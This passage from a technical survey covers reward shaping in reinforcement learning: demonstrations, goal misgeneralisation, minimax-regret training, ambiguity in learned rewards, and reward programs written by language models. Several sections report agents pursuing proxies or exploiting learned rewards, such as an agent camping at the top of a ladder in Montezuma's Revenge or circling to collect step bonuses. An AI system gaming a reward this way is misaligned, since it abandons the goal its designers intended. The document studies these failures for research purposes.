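On longer tasks, demonstrations and a shaped reward can complement each other. Nair and colleagues used 100 demonstrations recorded in virtual reality to teach a simulated arm to build a tower from blocks. Their sparse reward required every block to be in place. Their "step" reward gave a point at each time step for every block already in place, so it measured milestones rather than distance. With four blocks, the success rate was 0% with the step reward alone, 1% with the demonstrations alone, and 91% with both.

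The recordings seem to have helped the agent past a local optimum in the step reward. Without the imitation term, the agent added one block to the tower and then stopped, because another attempt might knock over the blocks already stacked. Restarting from recorded states had mixed effects. With four blocks, it raised success from 1% to 54% under the sparse reward but lowered it from 91% to 73% under the step reward. With six blocks and the step reward, it raised success from 4% to 32%. Each figure comes from only one or two runs.

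Two other studies cover part of the comparison. Li, Lu and Meng (2021), in *Human-Aware Robot Navigation via Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight Experience Replay*, trained a simulated robot to cross a crowd. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AtomicRL*, began with a robot policy that had already learned by imitation and added a reward for estimated progress through each part of the task. The table gives success rates:

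| Study | Neither aid | Shaped reward only | Demonstrations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nair and colleagues, four blocks | not run | 0% | 1% | 91% |
| Li and colleagues, crowd of five | 0% | 78% | 100% | not run |
| Zhang and colleagues, long robot tasks | not run | not run | 78.2% | 81.8% |

The crowd result favours demonstrations, but a program generated the 3,000 demonstration episodes, far more than anyone would record by hand. The version with the distance reward also had a collision penalty four times as large and twice the reward for arriving, so the distance term wasn't the only change. A third method reached 97% without demonstrations or a distance reward. It used hindsight experience replay and trained with one pedestrian before moving on to five.

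In *AtomicRL*, adding the progress reward to imitation and ordinary PPO raised the success rate by 3.6 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues argue that a lasting shaping reward can distract an agent from the final goal once it is good at the task, so they also tried reducing the reward's weight steadily to zero. With an improved version of PPO, the success rate was 87.8% without the progress reward, 89.0% with a constant weight and 89.6% with a falling one. If this test used 500 attempts, as their main evaluation did, the last two results differ by only three attempts, which is weak evidence for reducing the weight.

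Torrey's method derives the distance reward from a recording of one playthrough. The agent infers from it which contacts between objects lead to progress, for example that touching the key makes the door usable. It also maps which areas connect. It then rewards itself for getting closer to the next target along a route on this map, with a bonus of 100 for arriving. In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, these agents succeeded about 90% of the time after about 25 million actions.

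In the taxi game, Torrey's agents learned in about 2% of the time that other agents needed, although the others had a correct division of the task into sub-tasks and imitated demonstrations of those sub-tasks. Torrey credits this mainly to the distance reward, which is plausible, but did not test the method without it.

### How much to record

One recording can be enough if the agent uses it well. In *Fill in the Blanks*, Basiri Azad and Boedecker (2025) compute the value of each recorded step directly from the sparse reward. If a recording reaches the goal T steps after some state, they give the player's action in that state an initial value of about γᵀ. In the corridor, this gives all 14 recorded actions almost exactly their true values before training begins.

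The method needs a discount factor close to 1. With γ = 0.99, a state 100 steps from the goal gets a value of 0.37, but with γ = 0.95 it gets only 0.006, which a network's random errors could easily hide. Unsuccessful new steps can also pull the network's estimates towards zero and erase the values learned from the recorded steps, so every update includes a separate batch of recorded steps.

They tested the method on two control tasks, landing a spacecraft and making a two-legged figure run. A standard algorithm failed with the sparse reward, but their agents learned from as few as one recording, and faster with more, up to 50. Simply filling half of each training batch with recorded steps helped little. The agents had no distance reward, so the gain came from the recordings. Those recordings came from agents trained on dense rewards, so the experiment shows how useful good recordings are,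 but it doesn't account for the training needed to produce them or test human play.

In *Human-assisted reinforcement learning demonstrated on the Flappy Bird Game*, Ristovska and Šoberl used human play and compared the time it saved with the length of the recording. In Flappy Bird, the player taps to keep a bird in the air and steer it through gaps between pipes. Twenty-two volunteers played 1,496 games, and the researchers kept the 941 in which the bird passed at least one obstacle.

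Each training run used one recording. A Q-learning agent followed the recorded strategy the first time it reached a state from the recording, and after that it used its own estimates. The researchers sorted the recordings into 30 groups by score and ran the training 100 times with each group. Without a recording, agents needed 17,872 steps on average to learn the game, or about five minutes of play.

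Only recordings of up to about 15 seconds saved more training time than they lasted. Clips of about 3 seconds, in which the player passed a single obstacle, saved the most training time per second of recording. Longer recordings saved more in total, but the savings levelled off after about 30 seconds, presumably because the player had by then met most of the situations in the game.

The 15-second figure is only approximate, because training times without a recording varied so much that their average has a standard error of about 10 seconds. An error in that average would shift all the calculated savings together. Flappy Bird is also an easy case, since the agent had only 250 states to learn and got a reward at every step it survived. This left little exploration for the recordings to replace. In a game with a sparse reward, a recording that includes the first success could shorten training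 by far more than its own length.

The result gives designers a reason to record several short clips of different situations before making one long recording. The study didn't test this directly, because no agent received more than one clip. It also didn't use a distance reward, so it doesn't show whether short clips would still help an agent that had one.

### Human play after reward training

Demonstrations can also come after training on a distance reward. In *Stack more levels*, Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026) first trained PPO agents to play Super Mario Bros. with a reward of 1 the first time they reached each checkpoint and 5 for winning. The checkpoints were 16 tiles apart. Some agents also earned bonuses for killing enemies or collecting items. The researchers used checkpoints as a coarse distance reward so that agents could turn back for a coin without losing reward.

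These agents played well but not like people. After training on 50,000 levels, the item collectors won 85.5% of 1,000 new levels when given ten attempts at each. But in game states recorded from human play, the agents' preferred action matched the player's only 1.5% of the time on average.

The researchers then continued training with an added reward for actions that a second network couldn't distinguish from human ones. They used 50 human playthroughs for each style of play. Agreement with human players rose to 32.4%. Agents trained only on this imitation reward reached 39.7%, but they were less competent and their styles were harder to tell apart. The combined agents kept more of the style they learned from the first reward, although the imitation reward still had its full weight at the end of training.

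The demonstrations clearly made the agents' choices more humanlike. The study had no group trained with only the reward for winning, so it can't show how much of the agents' skill came from the checkpoints.

An agent may need neither demonstrations nor a shaping reward if the designer can make the task easier at first. In Generals.io, a strategy game on a grid, two players try to capture each other's base. An earlier agent combined imitation of expert games with potential-based shaping and reached the top 25 on the public leaderboard. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) dropped both and trained an agent that played against itself and learned only from wins and losses. It came first in all ten weekly rankings over two months and beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

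An untrained agent almost never captured a base by chance when the bases were at their full distance, so Straka and colleagues first placed them 2 to 6 steps apart and increased this to 17 to 28 steps as the agent improved. This method used distance to choose the starting positions and didn't change the reward. Restarts also change the starting positions rather than the reward, but they need a recording. The new agent also had a much faster simulator than its predecessor, so its success doesn't show that imitation and shaping had limited the earlier agent.

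## When the agent learns the proxy instead of the goal

An agent can train on a correct reward, win every training level and still pursue the wrong goal in a new one. Suppose the agent starts in a corridor with a key to its left and the goal to its right, behind a door that is locked in every training level. An agent that has learned to fetch the key and then go right behaves exactly like one that has learned to reach the goal by the shortest route, so both earn the same reward. If the door is open in a new level, the first agent still walks left for a key it doesn't need.

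*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) calls this failure *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent keeps its skills in the new situation but acts as if it were maximising a different reward. An agent that lacked those skills would get stuck or move at random.

An agent that waits beside the key to collect a closeness bonus has a different fault. It scores highly on the reward it trained on, whereas a misgeneralising agent scores badly, so a designer can tell the two apart by computing the training reward in the new level.

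### Keys, chests and corners

Langosco and colleagues trained PPO agents in mazes with keys and chests. Opening a chest used up a key and earned a reward, while picking up a key earned nothing. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agents usually collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although the delay reduced their discounted return. Some spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the icons in the corner of the screen that showed the keys they already held.

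In another maze, the agent was a mouse looking for cheese. The cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, and when the researchers moved it afterward, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. Agents trained with larger regions found the cheese more often in new mazes, but they still relied on the corner until the region was quite large.

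Sometimes the training reward doesn't determine which behaviour is correct. Agents trained to reach a yellow line later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and they chose the gem 89% of the time. Either choice is consistent with the training levels, because the goal there was always both yellow and a line.

A little variety in training can help a lot. In the platform game CoinRun, agents trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level ran past it when it was elsewhere. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar remedy in a game where agents gain a point for each apple and lose one when a monster hits them. Agents trained only on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, kept collecting protective shields after the monsters had gone, while agents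 trained on 100-step episodes did not.

An agent's value estimates may not reveal its goal. PPO trains one network to choose actions and another to estimate values. In CoinRun, the value network gave the highest values to positions next to the wall at the end of the level. But when Langosco and colleagues let agents pass through this wall, the agents kept going right in all 114 cases.

### Making rare levels count

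A handful of varied levels doesn't always fix the problem, because mistakes on rare levels barely lower the average return. In the corridor, making the needless detour for the key when the door is open reduces the return by 0.073. If only 1% of training levels have an open door, an agent that always fetches the key loses just 0.0007 on average. Training that stops within 0.001 of the best average return can therefore stop at this policy.

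*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) proves a general version of this result and proposes a different training objective. An agent's *regret* in a level is the best possible return there minus the agent's own. In the *minimax regret* method, an adversary chooses levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains to reduce it. An agent that always fetches the key has a regret of 0.073 in every open-door level, so the adversary would choose those levels no matter how rare they were.

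The guarantee assumes that the agent can see which level it is in. A policy can then play every level perfectly and have no regret in any of them, so the smallest possible maximum regret is 0. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in every level the adversary could have chosen.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid games. The cheese was usually in a corner in the first game and on a dish in the second. The third game had 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary levels, and 10 keys and 3 chests in rare ones. Rare levels made up 0.001% to 10% of the training levels, with runs at 0% and 100% for comparison.

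Ordinary training on random levels produced the intended behaviour in the corner and keys-and-chests games only when about 10% of the levels were rare ones. The dish game needed about 1%. In the corner game, every regret-based method succeeded when 1% of the levels were rare. The best of these methods, ACCEL with exact regret, stored high-regret levels, made small changes to them and trained on the results. It succeeded in all three games whenever the share of rare levels was above zero.

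However, calculating exact regret requires a program that can solve each level. The researchers also tried a practical estimate, which subtracts the agent's current average return in a level from the highest return it has had there. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in the keys-and-chests game. An agent rarely gets a high return by chance when there are only three chests, so the estimate can be too low. This is a serious weakness for key-and-door games, where early successes are also rare.

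The method also assumes that the reward is correct in the rare levels. Inverse reward design addresses the case where it isn't. Potential-based shaping causes no problem here because it doesn't change the differences between returns. Other kinds of distance reward could lead the adversary to choose levels where the agent is missing out on bonuses, so computing regret from the task reward alone is safer.

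### Goals left over from earlier training

Removing a distance reward partway through training may not make the agent forget it. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that earlier goals can persist. They trained 12 agents to find one kind of object in a maze, such as a red cross, and then trained copies of these agents to find a second kind, for a total of 108 agents. Each stage lasted 3 million steps.

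They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. There were 276 pairs of objects, some with colours or shapes that no agent had trained on, and each agent played 100 episodes with each pair. The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent. For 89.73% of the pairs they had held back, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

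Shape usually influenced these choices more than colour. Features of the first goal stayed attractive to the agent after the second stage, even if the second goal lacked them. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the second goal's other feature.

Brown and Young's model of training explains this pattern. In a simplified version, an object's value is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape, and training raises the goal's value to 2 by changing both features equally. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 1 each. A red diamond is then already worth 1, so training on it adds only 0.5 to red and 0.5 to diamond:

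| Feature | After red cross | After red diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 1.5 |
| Cross | 1 | 1 |
| Diamond | 0 | 0.5 |

The red cross is now worth 2.5 and the red diamond 2, so the agent should still prefer its old goal to the one it has just trained on.

The full model also allows some features to be easier to learn than others. When fitted only to agents with one training stage, it predicted the preferences of agents with two stages well. But a version that ignored the order of the stages predicted them nearly as well, so order seems to explain only a small part of the differences between agents. The study used one type of network and trained each agent only once. It also changed the goal object between stages and never removed a shaping reward, so it is only indirect evidence about what an agent keeps from a distance reward.

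### One recording fits many rewards

So far the reward has been correct. When a program infers the reward from human play, there is a further difficulty, because a recording can fit many different rewards. In the corridor, the shortest solution is the best policy under each of these:

- 1 for reaching the goal;
- 1 for reaching the goal and a single payment of 0.5 for picking up the key;
- nothing for reaching the goal, and a deduction of 1 for any action that differs from the player's.

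All three rewards fit the recording equally well, but they lead to different behavior when the door is open. The agent goes straight to the goal under the first reward, but goes to fetch the key under the other two.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out exactly how much ambiguity remains with unlimited data. Suppose the player is optimal and sometimes takes each of the best actions. If the recordings cover every state, a reward R fits them when some function Ψ satisfies

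E[R(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality only for the best actions. Ψ acts as the value function for the new reward. We can choose almost any Ψ and then set the rewards so that the player's actions achieve it exactly and all other actions fall short.

The recording constrains the reward even less in states the player never visits, such as cells 5 to 9 without the key. It therefore also fits a reward of 5 per step for standing at the locked door, as long as a large enough penalty for stepping right from cell 4 stops the agent from going there. If a new level started the agent in cell 7 without the key, the agent would go to the door and stay there.

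More recordings of the same perfect route wouldn't narrow down the possible rewards, but recordings with mistakes could. Suppose the player makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, according to a known formula. With unlimited data, the rewards that still fit the recordings would differ only by potential-based shaping, changes that leave each action's average reward the same, and changes to the reward for moves that can never occur. None of these affects the best policy in the recorded game. But a few playthroughs provide far too little data to reach this limit, and human mistakes don't follow such a neat formula.

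Even this amount of data might not be enough for a different game. Nobody can walk through a locked door without the key, so recordings of the locked corridor don't constrain the reward inferred for that move. In a level where the door is open, the same move could win the game. Skalse and colleagues prove that if rewards may depend on the next state, the inferred reward can be essentially arbitrary wherever the new game's moves work differently. They suggest combining data from several environments to reduce the ambiguity. For a key-and-door game, one recording with the door locked and one with it open would be more informative than two of the same level.

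### Means mistaken for ends

People also tend to judge a situation by what it will lead to. A person shown two short clips, one of an agent waiting beside the key and one of it waiting at the locked door, will probably prefer the first, although the agent earns nothing in either. A common way to learn rewards from such comparisons assumes that people prefer the clip with more reward in it, so it infers that being beside the key is rewarding in itself.

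Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) analyse this error in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. They assume that people judge a clip by the reward in it plus the value of the state where it ends. They prove that if people compare single moves from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states, the learned reward is the value function plus a constant. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

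Even a small amount of value in the mixture can be disastrous. Marklund and colleagues show this with a game of three states that never ends:

| State | True reward per step | Result of moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | Reaches the intermediate state with probability ε, otherwise stays |
| Intermediate | −1 | Reaches the goal |
| Goal | M | Returns to the common state |

The agent can also choose to stay in the common or the intermediate state. Let M = 100 and ε = 0.01. An agent that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one in the intermediate state and one at the goal. It earns 99 every 102 steps, or 0.97 per step, the best possible average. Staying in the intermediate state forever earns −1 per step, the worst possible average.

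Now suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives x for the intermediate state instead of −1. Staying there earns x per step, and going round the cycle earns (x + 100)/102. Staying is better if

x > (x + 100)/102, or x > 0.99.

A reward of 1 for the intermediate state is therefore enough to make the agent stay there forever, even though reaching the goal gives a reward of 100.

We can also calculate how much of the value function has to be mixed into the reward to make staying the best policy. Marklund and colleagues write the learned reward as (1 − β)r + βV\*, where r is the true reward, V\* is the value function and β is the proportion of V\* in the mix. V\* is 97 higher in the intermediate state than in the common one, and 99 higher at the goal. The intermediate state's value is close to the goal's because the agent can get from one to the other in a single step. With these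 values, β only has to be just over 0.02.

Marklund and colleagues prove that, for any fixed minimum β above zero, the best policy for the learned reward earns −1 per step if M is large enough and ε small enough. They conclude that a game is vulnerable when its high-reward states are hard to revisit and the agent can occupy a valuable low-reward state as often as it likes. They expect the problem to arise in many other games that meet these conditions, but they have proved it only for the three-state game.

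A key-and-door game meets both conditions, since reaching the goal ends the game and the agent can wait beside the key. A hand-designed closeness bonus has the same flaw. Using the learned values as a potential Φ would avoid the problem. In the three-state game, the differences Φ(s′) − Φ(s) cancel over each cycle and are zero when the agent stays in place, so they don't change the average reward of any policy.

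### The ladder in Montezuma's Revenge

Marklund and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent in Montezuma's Revenge that climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there. The agent came from the 2018 paper *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, in which Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained a network to infer rewards from comparisons between clips less than two seconds long. The agent never received the game's score. It used DQfD to learn from the inferred reward and from the same human recordings that Hester and colleagues had used.

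The ladder fits the two conditions fairly well. The agent could stay at the top indefinitely, but it couldn't keep collecting the same key. Marklund and colleagues go further and say the game ends once the agent completes the level, which is hard to reconcile with other agents' scores in the tens of thousands.

It is less clear that human anticipation caused the error. Ibarz and colleagues found that a new agent seriously exploited the reward when they trained it from scratch with a reward network they had stopped updating. In Montezuma's Revenge and two other games, the inferred reward rose dramatically while the true score collapsed. The reward networks in this test seem to have learned from a program that chose the clip with more points, which requires no anticipation.

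Ibarz and colleagues instead suggest that timing is the cause. Comparing two clips shows which one earned more points but not when, so the network can assign some of the reward to the moments just before the points were earned. In some runs, the program also automatically rated clips from the demonstrations above the agent's own, which could have taught the network to reward climbing the ladder itself. The ladder example is therefore good evidence that a learned reward can lead an agent to pursue a step toward the goal as if it were the goal, but weaker evidence about human judgement.

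Runs with human judges did worse in Montezuma's Revenge than runs with simulated ones. The human judges penalised deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. They also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, but this tended to trap agents in repetitive behaviour instead of helping them explore. These preferences were only part of the problem, because between 5% and 10% of the human labels were mistakes and Montezuma's Revenge was especially sensitive to them.

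It helped to keep collecting comparisons during training. When the agent started to exploit the reward, clips of that behaviour came up for comparison, and the next version of the reward network could correct the error. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when they stopped updating the network.

### Does a distance reward make misgeneralisation more likely?

There is a plausible argument that a distance reward makes an agent more likely to learn the proxy instead of the goal. Langosco and colleagues' agents learned to overvalue keys even though only chests gave a reward. The researchers expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that lead to reward more often, and they suggest that the agents learned to collect keys partly because keys were less sparse than opened chests. A distance reward directly reinforces every step towards a key, possibly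 long before the agent first wins. If early goals persist as they did in Brown and Young's mazes, the agent might keep overvaluing keys even after the distance reward is removed.

Shaping is meant to change how the agent learns, so it could affect whether the agent learns to always fetch the key or to fetch it only when needed. The main argument against this is that an exact potential leaves the ranking of policies unchanged in every training level, so it never makes fetching a useless key worthwhile. But if every training door is locked, the two policies have equal returns with or without shaping, so the ranking doesn't determine which one the agent learns.

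The effect may also depend on which potential the designer chooses. Suppose some training levels have an open door. A potential that always uses the key as the first target still rewards a step left from the start and penalises a step right, even though right is the better move. The route potential, recalculated for the open door, gives −0.066 for left and 0.075 for right, which gives the agent immediate feedback that the key is unnecessary. Both potentials preserve the best policy, but the first repeatedly directs the agent to a key it doesn't need. A good distance reward might therefore make misgeneralisation less likely.

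The closest experiments measure how often the agent succeeds, not which goal it pursues. *From Sparse to Dense* (Park, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse rewards with potential-based distance rewards in robot-arm and 3D navigation tasks, including mazes with random goal positions. Agents that switched from the sparse reward to the distance reward succeeded more often than agents that used one reward throughout or switched the other way. In *SA-VLA* (2026), frequent rewards for spatial progress made a robot policy learn faster and more steadily than sparse rewards, even when the tests used spatial arrangements it hadn't trained on. This counts against the idea that frequent rewards generally harm generalisation.

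*Exploring Exploration* (2020) proposes an experiment in which children and agents learn a maze with or without rewards along the route and then have to find the goal again after the best route is blocked. It predicts that those who had the rewards will take longer. This would test whether they can find another route, but the goal would stay in the same place.

No study appears to have tested whether distance rewards make goal misgeneralisation more likely. Researchers could test this directly in the keys-and-chests game by training some agents on the chest reward alone and others with an added distance reward, then counting how many useless keys each group collects when keys are plentiful.

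## Designing and testing a shaped reward

Most designers find a reward by trial and error. They write one, train an agent on it, watch what the agent does and adjust the numbers. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 24 experts how they had designed their most recent reward, and 92% said they had worked this way.

### What experts get wrong

Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people, all with research experience or advanced training in reinforcement learning, design a reward. Each had one hour. The game, Hungry Thirsty, is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's goal is to avoid being hungry for as many of its 200 steps as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. A reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not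 and thirsty or not.

A reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise would have been correct, and all the available learning algorithms could learn from it. But 97% of the participants added shaping, and 53% submitted a reward whose optimal policy was wrong in some layouts.

With food and water in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards were valid, but only 47% were valid with them in opposite corners. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 for being only one of the two, and −0.05 for being both. With opposite corners, the best policy under this reward is to stay hungry and keep drinking. On the 4-by-4 grid, the walk between food and water takes 3 steps in the easiest layout and 9 in the hardest, so an agent that has just drunk has a 73% chance of reaching the food before it gets thirsty in the easiest layout and a 39% chance in the hardest. When the chance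 is that low, the agent earns more by staying at the water and collecting 0.5 per step than by walking to the food.

The most common cause was people rating how good each situation was and using that rating as the reward. In the study, 83% reasoned this way, and only 30% mentioned that an agent adds up its rewards over time. The closeness bonus in the corridor comes from the same reasoning.

Trial and error can also fit a reward too closely to one learning algorithm. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and ended with one that was valid in the easy layout, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than their final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. This criterion is loose, because any discarded reward could meet it with any of the three algorithms.

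A larger experiment without participants is more convincing. Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did at the task. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking was almost uncorrelated with the old one (a rank correlation of 0.07). They also tested 107 rewards with four algorithms, and the correlations between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. These results come from one game, but they suggest that a weight tuned for one algorithm may need retuning for another. The researchers recommend writing two rewards, one that defines the task and one that the designer tunes like any other setting of the algorithm.

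### Checks on paper

A designer can find many errors in a reward without training an agent. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied 10 of them closely. At least 13 of the 19 used shaping, such as a reward for staying near the centre of the lane. Eight of the 10 papers studied closely used it, and none of those eight separated the shaping from the task reward or discussed whether it changed the best policy.

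Knox and colleagues propose eight checks. One is to compare the total rewards of two episodes that everyone would rank the same way. For example, a car that crashes halfway to its destination has done worse than one that never left its parking space, but the crash earned the higher total under 7 of the 9 rewards they could test. In the corridor, the closeness bonus of weight 0.1 fails the same check because waiting beside the key earns more than finishing.

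Another check works out how much risk a reward accepts. Let G be the total reward of an episode. The reward is indifferent between staying safe and taking a gamble with a probability p of success when

G(safe) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(failure).

By this measure, none of the nine driving rewards required a car to be safer than a drunk driver aged 16 or 17. The most cautious of them would have approved a car that crashed 2,000 times as often. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where this standard doesn't apply.)

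Suppose the only route through the corridor crosses a pit, and falling in ends the game with a reward of 0. Never moving also earns 0 and winning earns 0.88, so p, the chance of success above which an attempt is better than staying still, is 0. Even an attempt that will almost certainly fail is then worth making. A penalty of 1 for falling raises p to 0.53, and raising p to 0.99 takes a penalty of about 87. A penalty that large might teach a clumsy agent not to move at all. Knox and colleagues suggest starting training with a small penalty and raising it to the full value as the agent improves.

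The other checks are to look for

- shaping without a guarantee;
- loops that pay;
- outcomes that the reward leaves out or counts twice;
- tuning by trial and error;
- incomplete descriptions of the task.

Only one of the 10 papers fully described its reward, discount factor, ending conditions and length of a time step.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

A reward that passes every check in the designer's own levels can still fail in others. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that the agent treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer intended. They assume that the designer chose it because it led to good behaviour in the training levels:

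P(written reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(β · J).

J is the average return, under the intended reward, of an agent that follows the written reward in the training levels. β measures how reliable the designer is. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible intended reward.

Suppose the designer of the corridor writes a reward of 1 for the goal and 0.1 for the key. The agent initially assigns a 50% probability to each of two possible intentions: the reward as written, or a reward of 1 for the goal alone. If the door is locked in every training level, both rewards lead to the same behaviour. The designer could have written either reward with either intention, so the probabilities stay at 50%.

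Now the agent meets an open door. An agent that takes the reward literally would get 0.975 for fetching the key first and 0.951 for walking straight to the goal, so it makes the detour. A cautious agent compares the worst case for each option. Walking straight is worth 0.951 under both intentions, but the detour is worth only 0.878 if the key has no value, so the cautious agent walks straight.

If the designer had tested the reward in levels with an open door, the bonus would be much stronger evidence that the designer really values the key. With β = 100, the probability of this would rise to 99.9%.

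Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a grid world where the training map had grass, dirt paths and a target, and the test map also had lava. The written reward did not account for lava. An agent that followed it literally went straight through the lava, while an agent that combined the inferred probabilities with cautious planning went around it. The method also worked better than following the reward literally when the agent had no sensor built to recognise lava and had to notice that the raw readings were unfamiliar.

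The exact calculation is impractical because it requires solving the game for every reward the designer might have written. A less compute-intensive version trains one agent on the written reward, treats its behaviour in the training levels as a set of β demonstrations, and applies inverse reinforcement learning. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024) still lists the amount of computation this inference requires, and its simplified assumptions about rewards and environments, as the method's main limits.

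Inverse reward design also relies on the reward working in the training levels. The closeness bonus of weight 0.1 makes an agent wait beside the key even in the level it was written for, and the method would infer from this that the designer wanted the agent to wait there. If the agent is so cautious that it avoids everything unfamiliar, it will also avoid new things that are harmless or useful.

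### Advice that fades out

Some advice, such as "prefer moving right or down", is hard to express as a potential. An earlier method, *dynamic potential-based advice*, was meant to convert any reward R that expresses such advice into a potential. The program learns Φ(s, a) during training, with −R as its reward, so that the shaping reward comes to equal R. Its inventors argued that the best policy would stay the same as long as Φ started at zero. Suay and colleagues' dynamic method uses this approach.

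*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* locates the error in that argument. From any time t onwards, the shaping terms cancel and leave

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φₜ(s, a),

where Q′ is the action value with shaping. The leftover term is the current potential, and it being zero at the start of training doesn't help later on. Because Φₜ differs from one action to another, it can change which action looks best. In a 2-by-2 grid where the advice rewarded moves away from the goal, agents trained with this method never settled on the shortest route, even with extra exploration.

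Adding Φₜ(s, a) back when the agent chooses an action restores the best policy, but it also removes the benefit of shaping. In the same grid, agents with good advice learned more slowly than agents with none. Rewarding an action makes its Φ negative, and Φ becomes more negative as learning continues. Adding the newest value therefore penalises the recommended action by more than the earlier shaping had favoured it.

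The proposed replacement, *policy-invariant explicit shaping*, keeps the task values and the advice values separate, as described in the section on demonstrations. The weight on the advice, ξ, starts at 1 and falls by 1/C per episode. In a 20-by-20 grid and in Cart Pole, agents with good advice learned faster than agents without it.

The right speed depends on the quality of the advice. In the small grid, the best C was 5 for the bad advice and 50 for the good advice. The researchers found these values by trying several, which a designer with a single training run can't do.

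Badly wrong advice can control the agent's behavior for most of the schedule. For example, suppose the advice is the closeness bonus with weight 0.1, and C = 200. Multiplying the bonus by ξ reduces its effective weight to 0.1ξ, and an agent beside the key will fetch the key only when that weight is below about 0.0105. If the agent's estimates keep up with the changing weight, it will wait beside the key for about 180 of the 200 episodes.

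### Rewards written by language models

A language model can write the shaping reward as a short program. Wang and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a description of each game and had it write such a program. They trained a PPO agent on the result for 500 episodes and sent the model the success rate, the average return and warnings about likely faults. The model could revise its program up to three times before the full training of 3,000 episodes. These are some of the final success rates:

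| Game | No shaping | First attempt | After revision | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door Key, 8 by 8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Revision helped greatly in the two games with keys. In the other two, agents did best with no shaping at all.

The two most common faults were misreading how the game works, for example by mixing up the numbers that stand for actions, and *reward flooding*, in which small rewards at every step outweigh the reward for winning. Reward flooding affected the agent that walked in circles to collect 0.02 per forward step. Fifty such steps gave as much reward as a win, and the agent's success rate was about 5%.

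To detect flooding, the program issues a warning when the average shaped return is above 0.5 and the success rate is below 20%. This would catch an agent that waits beside the key for the closeness bonus, but it can also raise false alarms. The route potential gives a small reward for every step of waiting, so a long episode would trigger the warning even though the shaping leaves the best policy unchanged.

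False alarms seem to have done harm. When Wang and colleagues removed this warning, success in KeyCorridor rose from 71% to 100%, though each condition had only three runs. In two running and hopping tasks with no definition of success, the warning appeared every time, and the model kept deleting useful parts of its reward.

It is less clear that the diagnosis caused the gains. Longer training doesn't explain them, since agents without shaping reached only 4.7% success on Door Key with as many episodes as the revised method used in total. When the model revised its program from the numbers alone, success was lower than with the diagnosis, at 68.6% on Door Key and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. But adding a fixed list of common mistakes, still without a diagnosis of the program, raised success to 87.6% and 70.7%.

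Wang and colleagues therefore ran a fairer comparison in which the first attempt had the same list and a full description of the game's interface. Across three language models and two games, revision raised the average success rate in five of the six comparisons, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With ten runs per comparison, the test could have missed a real gain. Some first attempts also left little room for improvement, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro's on Door Key, which reached 99.5%.

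A simpler approach did nearly as well on Door Key, reaching 92.3%. The model wrote three rewards, and the best was kept after a brief test of each. In a separate experiment on that game, an estimated 96% of the variation in success came from differences between the generated rewards, and almost none came from differences between training runs. This gives a designer who uses a language model a reason to test several of its rewards before training repeatedly on one.

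### Potentials from a model's judgements

None of these rewards has to be potential-based, so each could change the best policy. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* avoids this by using a model's judgements only to build a potential. During training, a small vision-language model, which reads both images and text, receives pairs of pictures and a short description of the goal, and picks the picture that is closer to it. A network learns a score r(s) that agrees with these choices. The potential is

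Φ(s) = 0.9 / (1 + e^(−r(s))),

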